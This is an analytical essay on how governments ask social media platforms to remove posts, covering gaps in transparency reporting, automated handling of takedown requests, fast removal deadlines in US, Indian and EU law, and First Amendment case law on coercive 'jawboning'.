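Government requests for user data are better documented than requests for removal. Meta received 81,064 requests for user data from US authorities in the first half of 2025, and 77.3 percent came with an order not to tell the user. Informal takedown requests usually stay secret without such an order, and they may never appear in published counts.

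### Pressure on rules and rankings

An official can also ask a platform to change how it treats a whole subject. In August 2026 Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta adjust the algorithms of its social network Threads to limit the spread of posts about a 2025 traffic incident. The ministry could have restricted access to Threads if Meta refused. Meta found that the posts broke none of its rules, but it removed certain topics from the "Trending Now" list in Vietnam. The posts stayed in users' feeds and search results. Because Meta had not restricted any individual post, there was no obvious person to notify.

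The American record is more ambiguous. From 2018, CISA met regularly with companies including Twitter, Google, Facebook and Reddit, and the companies often reported changes to their content rules at these meetings. Scully asked them for one-page summaries of the rules to pass on to election officials. Asking for a summary does not pressure a company to change its rules, but a company that reports to a security agency before every election may start to consider the agency's preferences.

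The Senate committee makes a stronger claim about the Election Integrity Partnership, concluding that platforms changed their rules to get better ratings from it. In August 2020 the partnership published ratings of how fully each platform's rules covered election claims. Several platforms then changed their rules, and the partnership updated its ratings. The order of events fits the committee's explanation, but a presidential election was less than three months away and the companies had their own reasons to revise their rules.

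A rule change affects every later post on the subject, including posts no official has seen. Outsiders can at least compare the old rule with the new one, which they couldn't do if an official persuaded a company to lower a classifier's threshold instead.

### What the published totals leave out

The largest published figure is a poor measure of government requests. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a total of over 27 million restrictions under local law on Facebook and Instagram in the second half of 2025, down from 35 million in the first half of 2025 and 84.6 million in the second half of 2024. Meta attributes the fall to a reduction in automated blocking in Indonesia, one of a few countries where the law obliges the company to block content at scale.

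Meta counts restrictions rather than requests, so a post blocked in three countries adds three to the total. The total also includes restrictions that began with a complaint from a company or a member of the public. Most importantly, it excludes everything that Meta removed under its own rules, even if a government reported it. Meta would therefore count the 91 Saudi items that it blocked locally but not the 92 that it removed altogether. Nor would it count the drill clip, or the flood post if that had been on Facebook.

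Tumblr publishes the two kinds of removal separately. In the first half of 2025 it received 171 government requests, none from the United States, according to its owner, Automattic. It removed content for breaking Tumblr's own rules in 85 percent of cases and solely because of the government's demand in only 4 percent. A report that used Meta's method would therefore show the removals from about seven requests and omit those from about 145.

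Google counts government requests to review content under the company's own policies, so its figures include some informal flags. Its proportions also differ from Tumblr's. In the first half of 2026 Google received 4,006 requests from India, covering 65,091 items, according to IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026). Only Russia and South Korea sent more requests. Police sent 72 percent of the Indian requests. Google removed 19,883 items for violating Indian law and only 1,415 under its own policies. It took no action on 19,402 and said it had too little information to act on another 17,473.

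Worldwide figures for Google are easy to misread because one request can name many items, as Maynard, who helped write Google's report for a decade, explains in *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*. Voronoi (2026) puts the total for the first half of 2025 at about 25,000 but uses "items" and "requests" interchangeably. The figure almost certainly refers to requests, since India alone named more than twice that many items in six months of 2026.

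Even Google's broader method can't identify requests from officials who use the ordinary report button without naming their agency. Meta has cited this problem to argue that figures on informal requests would be of limited use. The argument has some merit, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't count the emails its specialist teams receive and answer.

The Oversight Board has repeatedly asked Meta to publish the number and outcomes of government requests based on Meta's own rules. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation as complete and said it would give no further updates. It pointed to its reports for the European Union, which cover requests from member states, and for Türkiye, but neither covers requests from American agencies.

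### Software that finds posts for officials

Every channel described so far depends on an official noticing a post. London's police used officers who knew the slang and the local rivalries, and sent fewer than three requests a day. Software could remove that limit by searching for posts on a subject and drafting a report about each one.

There is little public evidence that American agencies use AI to flag posts in bulk. The clearest documented attempt came from CISA, which hired Limbik and one other contractor to build pilot portals for monitoring online narratives and tracking misinformation. The Department of Homeland Security also funded the Center for Internet Security, which tried to build a portal through which election officials could report posts to platforms. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, which does not describe the tools as AI, none of these systems got past testing,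 partly because the social media companies said the systems couldn't work across different platforms.

A platform might not recognize bulk flagging if it happened. A report drafted by a language model can look like one typed by an official, and a report sent through the ordinary report button does not show who sent it.

### Censorship or information sharing

The Senate committee's majority calls CISA's work censorship. It says the agency pressured companies to act against protected speech and that Congress had never authorized it to do so. The majority blames the Biden administration in its report's subtitle, although the switchboarding it documents in most detail took place during the 2020 election, when Donald Trump was president.

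People involved in the work describe it as an exchange of information. The Election Integrity Partnership says its purpose was to let election officials, agencies, platforms and researchers share what they knew in real time. The posts that CISA forwarded to platforms came from election officials of both parties. A county clerk can recognize a wrong election date that a platform's reviewers might miss.

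Election officials and experts told CNN that CISA could counter false claims about voting without violating the First Amendment, though some officials doubted that a federal agency would do it effectively. One state official valued having several levels of government say, "That's false." Public corrections like these add to what voters can read, unlike flagging, in which officials ask a company to consider removing content.

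Scully testified that the companies were supposed to decide under their own policies, which supports the idea that CISA only passed on information. He also acknowledged that the platforms would not have moderated the posts if nobody had flagged them, which supports the other side. A flag can therefore cause a removal even when the company decides freely.

How often a company complies doesn't show whether it felt threatened. Meta removed content after 24 of the 28 London police requests, and the Oversight Board reported no threat by the police. In August 2026, Vietnam demanded that Meta restrict 100 pages and profiles linked to activists and political organizations abroad. Meta faced possible penalties and loss of access to the country if it refused, but it temporarily restricted 23 of them and did not restrict the rest.

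## What changes when software answers the request

A platform that receives a government request can have an employee or software handle it. The choice affects how many requests the platform can process, how quickly it acts, how many other posts it removes as a result, and what record remains of the official's role. The evidence for these effects is uneven. Public documents show fairly well that one request can lead to the removal of many posts and that platforms keep poor records of who made the request. The main evidence that a platform has carried out a government's requests within seconds is a single leak concerning Israel.

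### Capacity

Suppose a platform employs ten people to review government requests. If each spends five minutes on a request and works eight hours a day, the team can review 960 requests a day. If agencies sent 50,000 requests at once, the team would need about 52 working days to clear them. Software could clear them almost immediately, and the company would need little more than computing time to handle another 50,000.

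A slow review team protects speech in a crude way. Officials who expect a long wait have an incentive to report only the posts that matter most to them, and a company with a long backlog has an incentive to ask for a legal basis before it looks at anything. Software removes both incentives by shortening the wait and clearing the backlog.

Most known volumes are too low for this to matter yet. The 65,091 items that Indian authorities reported to Google in the first half of 2026 come to about 360 a day, which four of the imaginary reviewers could handle. London's police sent far fewer requests about drill music. Countries such as Indonesia, whose law requires blocking on a huge scale, are the exception. When Meta reduced its automated blocking there, its half-yearly total fell by about 57 million restrictions. Ten reviewers would need more than 160 years to decide that many.

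Platforms already have the capacity to handle informal flags in large numbers, but officials aren't sending that many. Officials would probably need software of their own to do so, like the portals that CISA's contractors never got past testing. The number of flags could also matter in court. Volokh sees a possible distinction between occasional and systematic attempts to persuade platforms in a 2023 appeals court decision, but he leaves open whether courts could apply it sensibly. The Supreme Court later reversed that decision on procedural grounds.

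### Delay

An employee who handles a request has time before removing the post to check a fact, ask the agency what it means, consult a lawyer or refuse. In the flood case, somebody might have called the shelter. An agent that deletes the post in less than a minute leaves no time for any of this. The company can still ask the same questions on appeal, but by then the post is down, and a warning about a closed shelter is of little use after the flood.

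Human reviewers may do less with the time than expected. A moderator with less than a minute per item does not call anyone. The specialists at Meta who handled the drill clip had much longer but still misread its slang. Google's record in India is more encouraging, because the company often took no action or found that it had too little information, but its figures do not show how much of that work people did.

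When only software processes a troubling request, there is also no employee who has read it and could object to it, describe it under oath or leak it.

### The leaked Meta data

In April 2025 whistleblowers gave internal Meta data to Drop Site News, a small American news organization, which published the results in *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign To Remove Pro-Palestine Posts*. The data covered takedown requests from the Israeli government since the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Meta had complied with 94 percent of them, removing more than 90,000 posts "in an average of 30 seconds".

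The requests linked to an average of 15 items each. Every request used the same text, which described the October 7 attack and cited Israeli law and Facebook's rules but never explained what was wrong with a particular post. Only 1.3 percent of the requests concerned users in Israel, while more than half concerned users in Egypt, Jordan or the Palestinian territories.

The whistleblowers said that people at Meta almost always review requests sent through its special channels for governments, but that the company made an exception for Israel and removed posts without human review. They also said Meta then used the results to train its moderation software.

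Meta (2025) rejected the allegations in a reply to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects companies' responses to such reports. "We don't take content down simply because someone tells us to," it wrote. Meta said it first checks content against its policies and, if the content breaks none of them, conducts a legal review and human rights due diligence. In the published extracts, Meta does not address the 30 seconds or the claim about human review. A policy check by software alone would be consistent with its description.

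The compliance rate is the best-supported claim in the leak, because Israeli officials have announced similar figures. The State Attorney's Office claimed 92 percent for 2023, according to The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026). EFF gives a reported rate of 94 percent for the first five weeks after the attack, when Israeli authorities sent platforms 9,500 requests, 60 percent of them to Meta. But a high rate does not show whether people or software made the decisions. Meta also complied with most of the London police's requests, and people made the decision in the one case that the Oversight Board examined closely.

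Other company records from 2026, seen by The Intercept, also support the claim of identical wording. In them, Israel used the same language about October 7 to request the removal of posts about its war with Iran. Evelyn Douek, now a law professor at Stanford, told The Intercept that the repetition suggests Israeli officials "don't expect their requests are being reviewed very carefully". The two outlets have some connection, since two of the four Drop Site reporters have also worked for The Intercept.

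The 30-second figure comes only from the leak, and the article doesn't explain what Meta was timing. If it was the time spent on each post, a person could have done the work. At that pace, 90,000 posts take 750 hours, or about 94 working days for one reviewer, and the data covered roughly 18 months. If it was the time from the arrival of a request to the removal, human review is very hard to believe. Without the definition, the figure doesn't show whether software acted alone, and the claim that it did depends on what anonymous insiders told the reporters.

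The article estimates that Meta's expanded automated enforcement removed, banned or suppressed an additional 38.8 million posts after late 2023. This is the article's largest number and the one to treat with the most caution. War produces more propaganda, graphic footage and threats, so the total would have risen even if Israel had never written to Meta. The article does not separate the effect of the war from the effect of Israel's requests.

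### Spread

An official who reports one post may cause the removal of many through hash matching, which took down 112 copies of the drill clip.

Copies can also disappear from platforms that never received the request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, encourages companies to share hashes of intimate images published without consent so that other platforms can block them. This is a good use of the technique because the harm lies in the image itself, but a shared hash would block a news photograph in the same way.

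Training spreads a removal decision less predictably. The platform stores the removed post with a label such as "incitement", and developers later include it among the examples used to train a classifier. The new version gives slightly higher scores to similar posts, and some of those scores now pass the threshold for removal. The users who wrote those posts lose them because of a request about somebody else's post, and they have no way of finding this out.

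Platforms routinely train software on earlier decisions, so this part of the Drop Site account is plausible. Nobody outside Meta can say how large the effect is, because the 90,000 posts could be a large or trivial share of the company's training examples for Arabic political speech. A 2022 audit commissioned by Meta had already found that the company removed too much Arabic content, so a classifier that makes the same mistake today may not have learned it from Israel's requests.

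The two kinds of spread also differ in how easily a company can undo them. An engineer can delete a hash in a moment and restore the matching posts. To undo the effects of a wrong label, the company has to find and correct it, retrain the classifier, and then look for the posts that the old version removed.

### A record without a requester

The log of a removal usually needs to include only the post, the rule and the action. If the software has no field for the source of a report, or leaves it empty, the log shows only a rule violation. The source is then also missing from the notice to the user, the published statistics and any file a court later demands.

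Meta's statements are the best evidence here. In 2022 consultants recommended that Meta publish how many reports it receives from governments about legal content that may break its rules. Three years later, in its final update on their recommendations, Meta (2025) said it was still working out how to build "the necessary internal data logging infrastructure", explaining that government requests arrive in many formats. It has since closed a similar recommendation from the Oversight Board.

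The same consultants had asked Meta to tell users exactly how a post broke a rule when the post led to a strike, a penalty that counts toward suspension. Meta said it already did so in the vast majority of cases but was not prioritizing the rest.

This problem predates software. A telephone call between an official and a policy manager may leave no record, but the manager can remember it, and investigators can question the manager years later.

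### Deadlines that favor software

A law can push platforms toward automatic removal without mentioning software, by setting a deadline and leaving the method to them. Bloch-Wehba described this approach in 2020, when several countries had begun to require the removal of unlawful content within a fixed time, in some cases 24 hours. She argued that platforms will tend to remove too much where their obligations are unclear, and that law enforcement gains influence over how platforms design their systems.

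The table shows how many of the hypothetical reviewers a platform would need if all 50,000 requests arrived at once. The deadlines come from an American law on intimate images, an Indian rule on unlawful content and a European Union law on terrorist content.

| Deadline | Requests one reviewer can finish in time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours (two shifts) | 192 | 261 |
| 3 hours | 36 | 1,389 |
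| 1 hour | 12 | 4,167 |

Few platforms will ever face such a batch. For a small company, the time a request arrives matters more than the number of requests. A forum with six employees can easily handle one order a week, but not if it arrives at 3 a.m. and has a 4 a.m. deadline.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate photos and videos published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes made with AI. That person, or someone authorized to act for them, can send the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

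An official cannot use this process against a post like the one about the flood. The Act is relevant because it gives platforms a federal reason to build fast removal systems and makes wrongly leaving an image up far more expensive than wrongly taking one down. A platform that fails to comply risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to FTC (2026) guidance. It is not liable for removing a lawful image if it acted in good faith on facts that made unlawful publication apparent. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) describes a strong incentive to remove content on the basis of the notice, a problem that algorithmic false positives make worse.

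The National Law Review points out that a company has only 48 hours to verify the request, find the image and its copies, coordinate its teams and document what it did. It advises companies to test duplicate-detection tools before the first request comes in.

The newer law gives the uploader little say. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law on which many takedown systems rely, a user can send a counter-notice, and the service generally restores the material unless the copyright owner sues. The newer law has no process for counter-notices or restoration, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. An article in The Regulatory Review suggests that Congress may have left it out deliberately to spare victims a second ordeal. That is a serious reason, since a counter-notice could force a woman to argue with the man who posted her photograph. The same article predicts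 that people will abuse the takedown process, and criticizes the lack of liability for fraudulent notices.

The Act's removal duty is also broader than its criminal ban on publishing intimate images of adults, because only the ban has an exception for images that are a matter of public concern. A news site could therefore have to remove an image that its users had a right to publish, although such cases are probably rare.

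EFF's *TAKE IT DOWN Act One Pager* warns that powerful people will use the law to remove content they dislike. It cites President Trump, who told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law himself. The law covers only intimate images, so it does not entitle a politician to have ordinary criticism removed. But a politician could still use it that way if a platform's software accepted any properly completed form without checking the image.

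The removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026. The FTC opened a complaint site and sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn photographs of clothed people into sexualized images. The FTC wrote that the companies appeared to offer victims no way to request removal. These companies are easy targets, and the letters provide no evidence about wrongful removals on large platforms. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to add removals under the Act to their transparency reports, so that the public could see whether the warnings of abuse had come true.

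The FTC's guide for businesses also shows that better records are possible. It instructs platforms to give every removal request an identifying number and to tell the sender what happened, but it includes nothing similar for the person whose post came down.

### India's three hours and the Sahyog portal

Since February 20, 2026, platforms in India have had three hours instead of 36 to remove or block content after a government or court order, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026). The amendments that shortened the deadline also expanded platforms' duties to detect certain content on their own, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*.

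Many of these orders rely on section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act. Section 79 normally protects platforms from liability for what users post, much as Section 230 does in the United States. Section 79(3)(b) withdraws that protection if a platform fails to act after the government notifies it of unlawful content. The government has described the purpose of Sahyog, its portal for sending such notices, as automating the notification process. If a platform connects its own removal software to the portal, notices can be sent and posts removed without a person being involved in either step.

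*‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) reports that Indian officials use the provision to force Meta, X and others to take down posts, with little transparency or legal recourse for users. The accountability gap in the United States is similar, except that the Indian notice has legal force.

X challenged the system in court, arguing that content should be blocked under another section of the Act, which has more safeguards. The Karnataka High Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, partly because the constitutional right to free speech belongs to Indian citizens and X is a foreign company. X said it would appeal.

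In August 2026 the Supreme Court of India halted the pending challenges to the central government's Sahyog portal while it considers a government request that it decide the constitutional question itself, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* specifies that the order covers four cases in the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts. Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reports that the Bombay court then indefinitely postponed the petitions of comedian Kunal Kamra and lawyer Haresh Jagtiani.

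Platforms remain subject to the system in the meantime. A court in a third state, Gujarat, had directed X to join Sahyog, and on August 14 X asked the court to modify that direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

In the first half of 2026, Google removed only about a third of the items that Indian authorities named, even though India's new three-hour limit was in force for more than four of those six months. The figures mix binding orders with other requests, so they are an imperfect test of whether the limit leads to automatic obedience. They still show that a very large company can keep refusing under a short deadline. A smaller one, without Google's lawyers, may find removal safer.

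### One hour in the European Union

The EU's regulation on terrorist content online has applied since June 2022. It lets an authority in any member state order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour. The authority must normally explain the procedure to the platform at least 12 hours before sending it a first order. A company that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue.

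One hour gives a platform time to confirm that an order is genuine, but hardly enough to contest it. The regulation requires the order to state reasons and lets both the platform and the user challenge it in court. The platform must tell the user about the removal, although the authority can require secrecy for six weeks and extend it for another six. An authority can demand extra precautions from a platform that terrorists often use, but it cannot require the platform to use automated tools.

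An EU user whose post is removed under such an order is therefore in some ways better off than the woman in Tennessee. The removal may be nearly as fast, but a named authority has ordered it and has to defend it. An informal flag in the United States has no deadline and produces no document that a user could challenge.

### What is known about American agencies

The published evidence on American agencies documents no case in which software acted on an agency's flag without human review. Most of that evidence dates from 2020 and describes people both sending and handling the flags, as in CISA's exchanges with Twitter. It is too old and incomplete to show that software never acts on a flag without review.

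There are good reasons to suspect that software already answers some American officials' takedown requests. Officials sometimes use Meta's ordinary report button, which may send their reports to the same automated review as anyone else's. If an American official has used the button and the software upheld the report, the post was removed without human review. Neither Meta nor the official would necessarily know this had happened. This is an inference from how the system works, and no known case confirms it.

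The special channels are harder to judge. Meta did not specify whether the reviews that language models took over from people in 2026 included any government requests. If the whistleblowers are right about Israel, Meta was willing to make such an arrangement for one government, but that does not show that an American agency has one.

### Using software to resist requests

A company can also program its software to protect speech against officials. The agent that deleted the flood post could have rejected the request because the note offered no evidence. Software isn't subject to the career worries or fatigue that can lead an employee to give in to an agency. A company can set it to refuse every request that doesn't cite a law or rule the post breaks.

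A platform can also hide the sender of a request from the model. If the model receives only the post and the rule, a federal agency's involvement cannot influence its decision. Something similar happened by accident when an ordinary reviewer restored the drill clip. But hiding the sender also removes useful information, since a county clerk's report about an election date deserves more weight than a stranger's.

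The company still chooses the settings and has the same reasons to please the government. The refusals that The Intercept and Meta describe came from policy decisions. Israel wanted a general rule against images of war damage on its territory. The Intercept's source said that Meta had so far declined, a decision that no setting would have made for the company.

Equal treatment of requests also doesn't guarantee equal treatment of speakers. Suppose a broad rule against misinformation covers 1,000 posts about the flood, of which 500 blame the agency and 500 praise it. If the agency reports only the critical posts, software that applies the rule consistently will remove those 500 and leave the rest up. The rules themselves can favor one side. Meta bans much praise of Iran's Revolutionary Guard but has no such ban for the American or Israeli military, so software that applied Meta's rules faithfully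 to posts about the 2026 war would have removed more from one side.

Software's clearest advantage is logging. It can easily store the sender, the full text of the request, the rule, the score and the version of the model. Engineers could then run the decision again without the agency's note to see whether the post would still have come down, which is impossible with a human reviewer. The result would not be conclusive, because without the flag the software might never have examined the post. But it would be far better evidence than exists now about whether a request made a difference, provided that somebody outside the company could see it.

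## When government pressure violates the First Amendment

Government officials may ask a platform to remove a post as long as they don't coerce it. A complete log of the flood post's removal would record what the relief agency sent and what the software did with it, but wouldn't establish whether the agency's request was coercive and therefore illegal. Judges first distinguished requests from coercion long before social media, in a case about paperbacks and magazines, and they have not always agreed on what counts as coercion.

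### Rhode Island's book lists

In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. Its members voted on which books and magazines were "objectionable" for people under 18 and sent the titles to distributors. One was the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* quotes a typical letter, in which the commission's secretary wrote that police chiefs had the same list and that the attorney general "will act for us in case of non-compliance". The commission could not prosecute anyone or order a book off the shelves. But police officers visited after the letters arrived, and the publishers' distributor stopped circulating the titles.

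Bantam Books and three other publishers sued. The Rhode Island Supreme Court rejected their First Amendment claim because the distributor had been free to disregard the letters. The US Supreme Court reversed in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Justice William Brennan agreed that the distributor would have broken no law by refusing to cooperate, but wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them.

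The Court's main concern was that the letters bypassed the courts. In a prosecution, the state would have had to prove that a book was legally obscene. The commission's lists made that unnecessary, and the attorney general conceded that they included several books that were not obscene. Brennan still allowed officials to consult distributors privately if the officials were genuinely trying to help them obey a valid law.

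### A sheriff and two credit card companies

*Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015) arose after Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, tried to cut off money to Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried ads for sex-related services. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard, asking them to "immediately cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy ads there. He cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company for a contact person. His staff also warned Visa that the tone of a coming press conference would depend on its answer. Both companies stopped allowing their cards to be used to buy ads on Backpage.

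The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled for Backpage even though Dart could not have prosecuted the companies under the law he cited and their executives denied that he had coerced them. The judges reasoned that a threat is unlawful even if it is empty and the recipient ignores it. They also had a staff memo that recommended reminding the companies of "their own potential liability". A court therefore doesn't have to accept a platform's assurance that it made its own decision, although that assurance is useful evidence for an official.

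### One flag through Twitter's portal

The closest precedent for the flood case began on November 12, 2020, when Rogan O'Handley, a lawyer and political commentator, tweeted "Audit every California ballot" and called election fraud "rampant". Five days later, California's Office of Elections Cybersecurity flagged the tweet through a Twitter portal open to election officials in at least 38 states. The office complained that O'Handley had ignored the state's audits and was creating "disinformation and distrust". Twitter labeled the tweet as disputed, limited access to it and gave his account a strike. After four more strikes for later posts, Twitter suspended him permanently.

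In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of O'Handley's lawsuit, concluding that the state had not violated federal law by notifying Twitter of a tweet that might break the company's rules. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Wins Appeal Over 'Censorship' of Election Fraud Post* (2023) summarized the ruling as finding that O'Handley had failed to show coercion.

The office had boasted that platforms removed 98 percent of the nearly 300 posts it flagged. In discussing Twitter's own liability, the Ninth Circuit treated this figure as a sign that the state and the companies shared a goal, and added that Twitter "was free to ignore" the request. The Rhode Island Supreme Court had said much the same about the book distributor in 1961. The important difference is that the letters to the distributor mentioned the attorney general and police officers followed up on them, whereas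 O'Handley alleged a single message with no threat.

In a ruling filed with the Supreme Court in 2025, a later Ninth Circuit panel held that *O'Handley* controlled another case involving the same office. In that case, YouTube had removed an election integrity video by the conservative group Judicial Watch after the office contacted the company.

### The NRA's insurers

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. Several of them sold or administered policies carrying the name of the National Rifle Association (NRA), and some of those policies violated state law. According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's of London after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and told them that her department would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She later sent insurers and banks letters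 encouraging them to review the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA, and Lloyd's ended its relationship with the group.

The Second Circuit dismissed the case, calling Vullo's language even-handed and her enforcement legitimate. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). It held that a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action", and that the official made the threat in order to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true and did not decide whether they were.

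### What courts weigh

Appeals courts usually consider four factors:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
- whether the recipient perceived a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences

No single factor is decisive. Vullo's letters were polite, and Dart had no power to bring the charges he hinted at. Courts have to consider the factors together and ask how a reasonable recipient would have understood the official.

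An official's authority over the recipient affects how the recipient interprets what the official says. Volokh, who was one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo*, draws on labor law, where the Supreme Court has recognized that employees, because they depend on their employer for a living, notice implied threats that a disinterested listener would miss. He suggests that companies may interpret their regulators' statements in the same way. Under his approach, officials could still make requests but would have to make clear that refusing carries no penalty.

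### The division that *Vullo* may have settled

The Supreme Court decided no cases of this kind between *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, and lower courts developed conflicting approaches. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) sorts their decisions into two groups. Some judges focused on whether an official meant to coerce and what effect the pressure had. Others also required a threat strong enough to leave the recipient little real choice.

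Two disputes about billboards show the difference. In *R.C. Maxwell v. New Hope* (1984), a borough asked a bank to remove "unsightly" billboards from its land and mentioned possible legal proceedings. The bank, which hoped to develop the land, agreed. Its manager testified that it wanted to stay in the council's "good graces". The Third Circuit found no coercion, partly because the most the council could threaten was proceedings under a zoning ordinance that had not yet been drafted.

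In *Okwedy v. Molinari* (2003), the borough president of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company to object to a religious group's anti-gay billboards, and pointed out that the company derived "substantial economic benefits" from its business in the borough. Although he had no direct regulatory power over billboards, the Second Circuit let the group's lawsuit proceed because a jury could find an implied threat in the letter.

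Lakier argues that *Vullo* should settle the division in favor of the broader approach. The Supreme Court allowed the NRA's claim even though Vullo's strongest tool was an offer of leniency, and it cited *Okwedy* with approval. It also treated the recipient's reaction as evidence of what the official had conveyed, not as a requirement, so a threat can be unconstitutional even if it fails. Under the resulting rule, which Lakier calls categorical, officials may never use threats or promised benefits, however small, to make a private company suppress speech.

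Lakier's reading fits the result well, because a court that required an overwhelming threat would have had trouble letting the NRA's case proceed. But she acknowledges that the justices kept closely to the facts and did not expressly reject the narrower decisions. At least one commentator has treated *Vullo* as a procedural ruling. A judge who prefers the stricter approach could limit *Vullo* to regulators who offer a company a deal.

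Even if Lakier is right to criticize the Ninth Circuit for requiring threats that "overwhelm the private party", O'Handley would probably still lose, because the message from California's election office contained no threat.

### Requests without a threat

Appeals courts have generally let officials ask private businesses to drop speech as long as the officials don't coerce them, as Volokh shows from several cases. In 1980 a New York City welfare administrator wrote to department stores urging them not to sell a board game called "Public Assistance—Why Bother Working for a Living", and said their cooperation would be "a genuine public service". The Second Circuit found the letter lawful. Volokh notes that the administrator had no enforcement authority over the stores, and asks how the case would have looked if a sheriff had written the letter.

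Volokh gives practical reasons for allowing such requests. An official may know that a news story would expose an intelligence source or alert a suspect, and an editor may be glad to learn this before publishing. Volokh doubts that such a warning violates the First Amendment.

He also sketches an opposing argument based on the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, but doesn't decide whether it is right. If you search your roommate's papers on your own initiative and give what you find to the police, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply. If the police asked you to search, it may apply, even if they made no threat. By analogy, a removal that an official requested might count as the government's act.

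Volokh also uses Fourth Amendment cases to support his possible distinction between occasional and systematic requests. Airport screeners looking for weapons may tell the police about drugs or cash they happen to find. In 1989, the Ninth Circuit objected to an established arrangement for passing on these finds, especially one that paid rewards. Volokh calls the analogies imperfect because they come from a different amendment.

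The Fifth Circuit went further in *Missouri v. Biden* (2023), finding that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had probably violated the First Amendment without coercing anyone. The court found that the agency had significantly encouraged platforms to restrict posts, because it advised them on what counted as misinformation and they changed their rules to follow its guidance. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Murthy*, so it is no longer binding, though Volokh thinks its reasoning may still persuade some judges. Lakier thinks a ban on encouragement would outlaw a great deal of legitimate advice.

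### Applying the factors to an automated flag

In the flood case, the relief agency's note was short and polite and mentioned no consequences. The agency doesn't regulate social media companies. No employee read the note, so nobody at the company can say it felt like a threat. On these facts, a court would very probably find no coercion.

The company would have more reason to worry about refusing the same note if it came from the FTC, which can seek civil penalties from platforms under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But the FTC's power alone would not make the note coercive. Lakier criticizes the Fifth Circuit for treating the FBI's requests as coercive merely because of the agency's power. She wants courts to examine what the agents wrote, how they wrote it and how the companies understood it.

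An agency's flag may be coercive even if only an AI agent reads it. Under *Vullo*, the issue is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct as a threat, so a plaintiff doesn't need a witness who was frightened. A court would look for a threat that could have been understood by the managers who decided how the AI agent would treat the agency's flags, since they work for a company that may have a license to lose.

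Officials can also violate the First Amendment without using threatening words. In *Bee See Books v. Leary* (1968), New York City's police commissioner stationed uniformed officers all day in shops that sold racy books and magazines. The officers made no requests and refused to explain why they were there. Sales fell by as much as half in some shops, and a federal court held that the policy was an unconstitutional restraint. But the uniforms frightened customers, and an online form read only by software doesn't have that effect, so the case would help the woman in Tennessee only if she could point to pressure outside the form.

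### Treating each flag as persuasion

A court could judge each flag alone and treat it as lawful persuasion. The term fits poorly when no person considered the flag, but courts generally allow requests that carry no threat. This reading has the strongest support in case law. In *O'Handley*, the state won despite a dedicated portal and a very high removal rate.

In *O'Handley*, Twitter's moderators reviewed each flagged tweet before acting, whereas in automated moderation a machine compares the post with the rule. A judge who followed *O'Handley* would probably not change the result for that reason alone, because the Ninth Circuit emphasized that Twitter had applied its own policy, and a company can apply its policy through software as well as through employees.

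The weakness of this approach is that it considers a flag in isolation. In *Vullo*, the Supreme Court faulted the Second Circuit for considering the NRA's allegations that way. If an official threatened the company last year, a court should take that threat into account when evaluating this year's polite flag.

### A fast lane built under pressure

Suppose a regulator tells a platform's executives that their merger will get an easier review if the company answers government flags within a minute. The company builds a special form for these flags and connects it to a moderation agent. Even though every later flag is polite, the company is carrying out the bargain each time it removes flagged content.

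*Vullo* strongly supports treating the regulator's offer as unconstitutional, even if the company never removes a post. The arrangement in the NRA's case was also lasting, since Lloyd's told its underwriters to end existing agreements with the NRA and make no new ones.

A closer example is *Writers Guild v. FCC* (1976). The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had pressed television networks to keep sex and violence out of early evening programs. Network executives testified that they had adopted this policy independently, but a federal judge in California disbelieved them and found that they would not have adopted it without the threat of regulation. The Ninth Circuit vacated the ruling in 1979 and sent the First Amendment question to the FCC, which later cleared its chairman. The judge's reasoning is therefore useful to plaintiffs but not binding.

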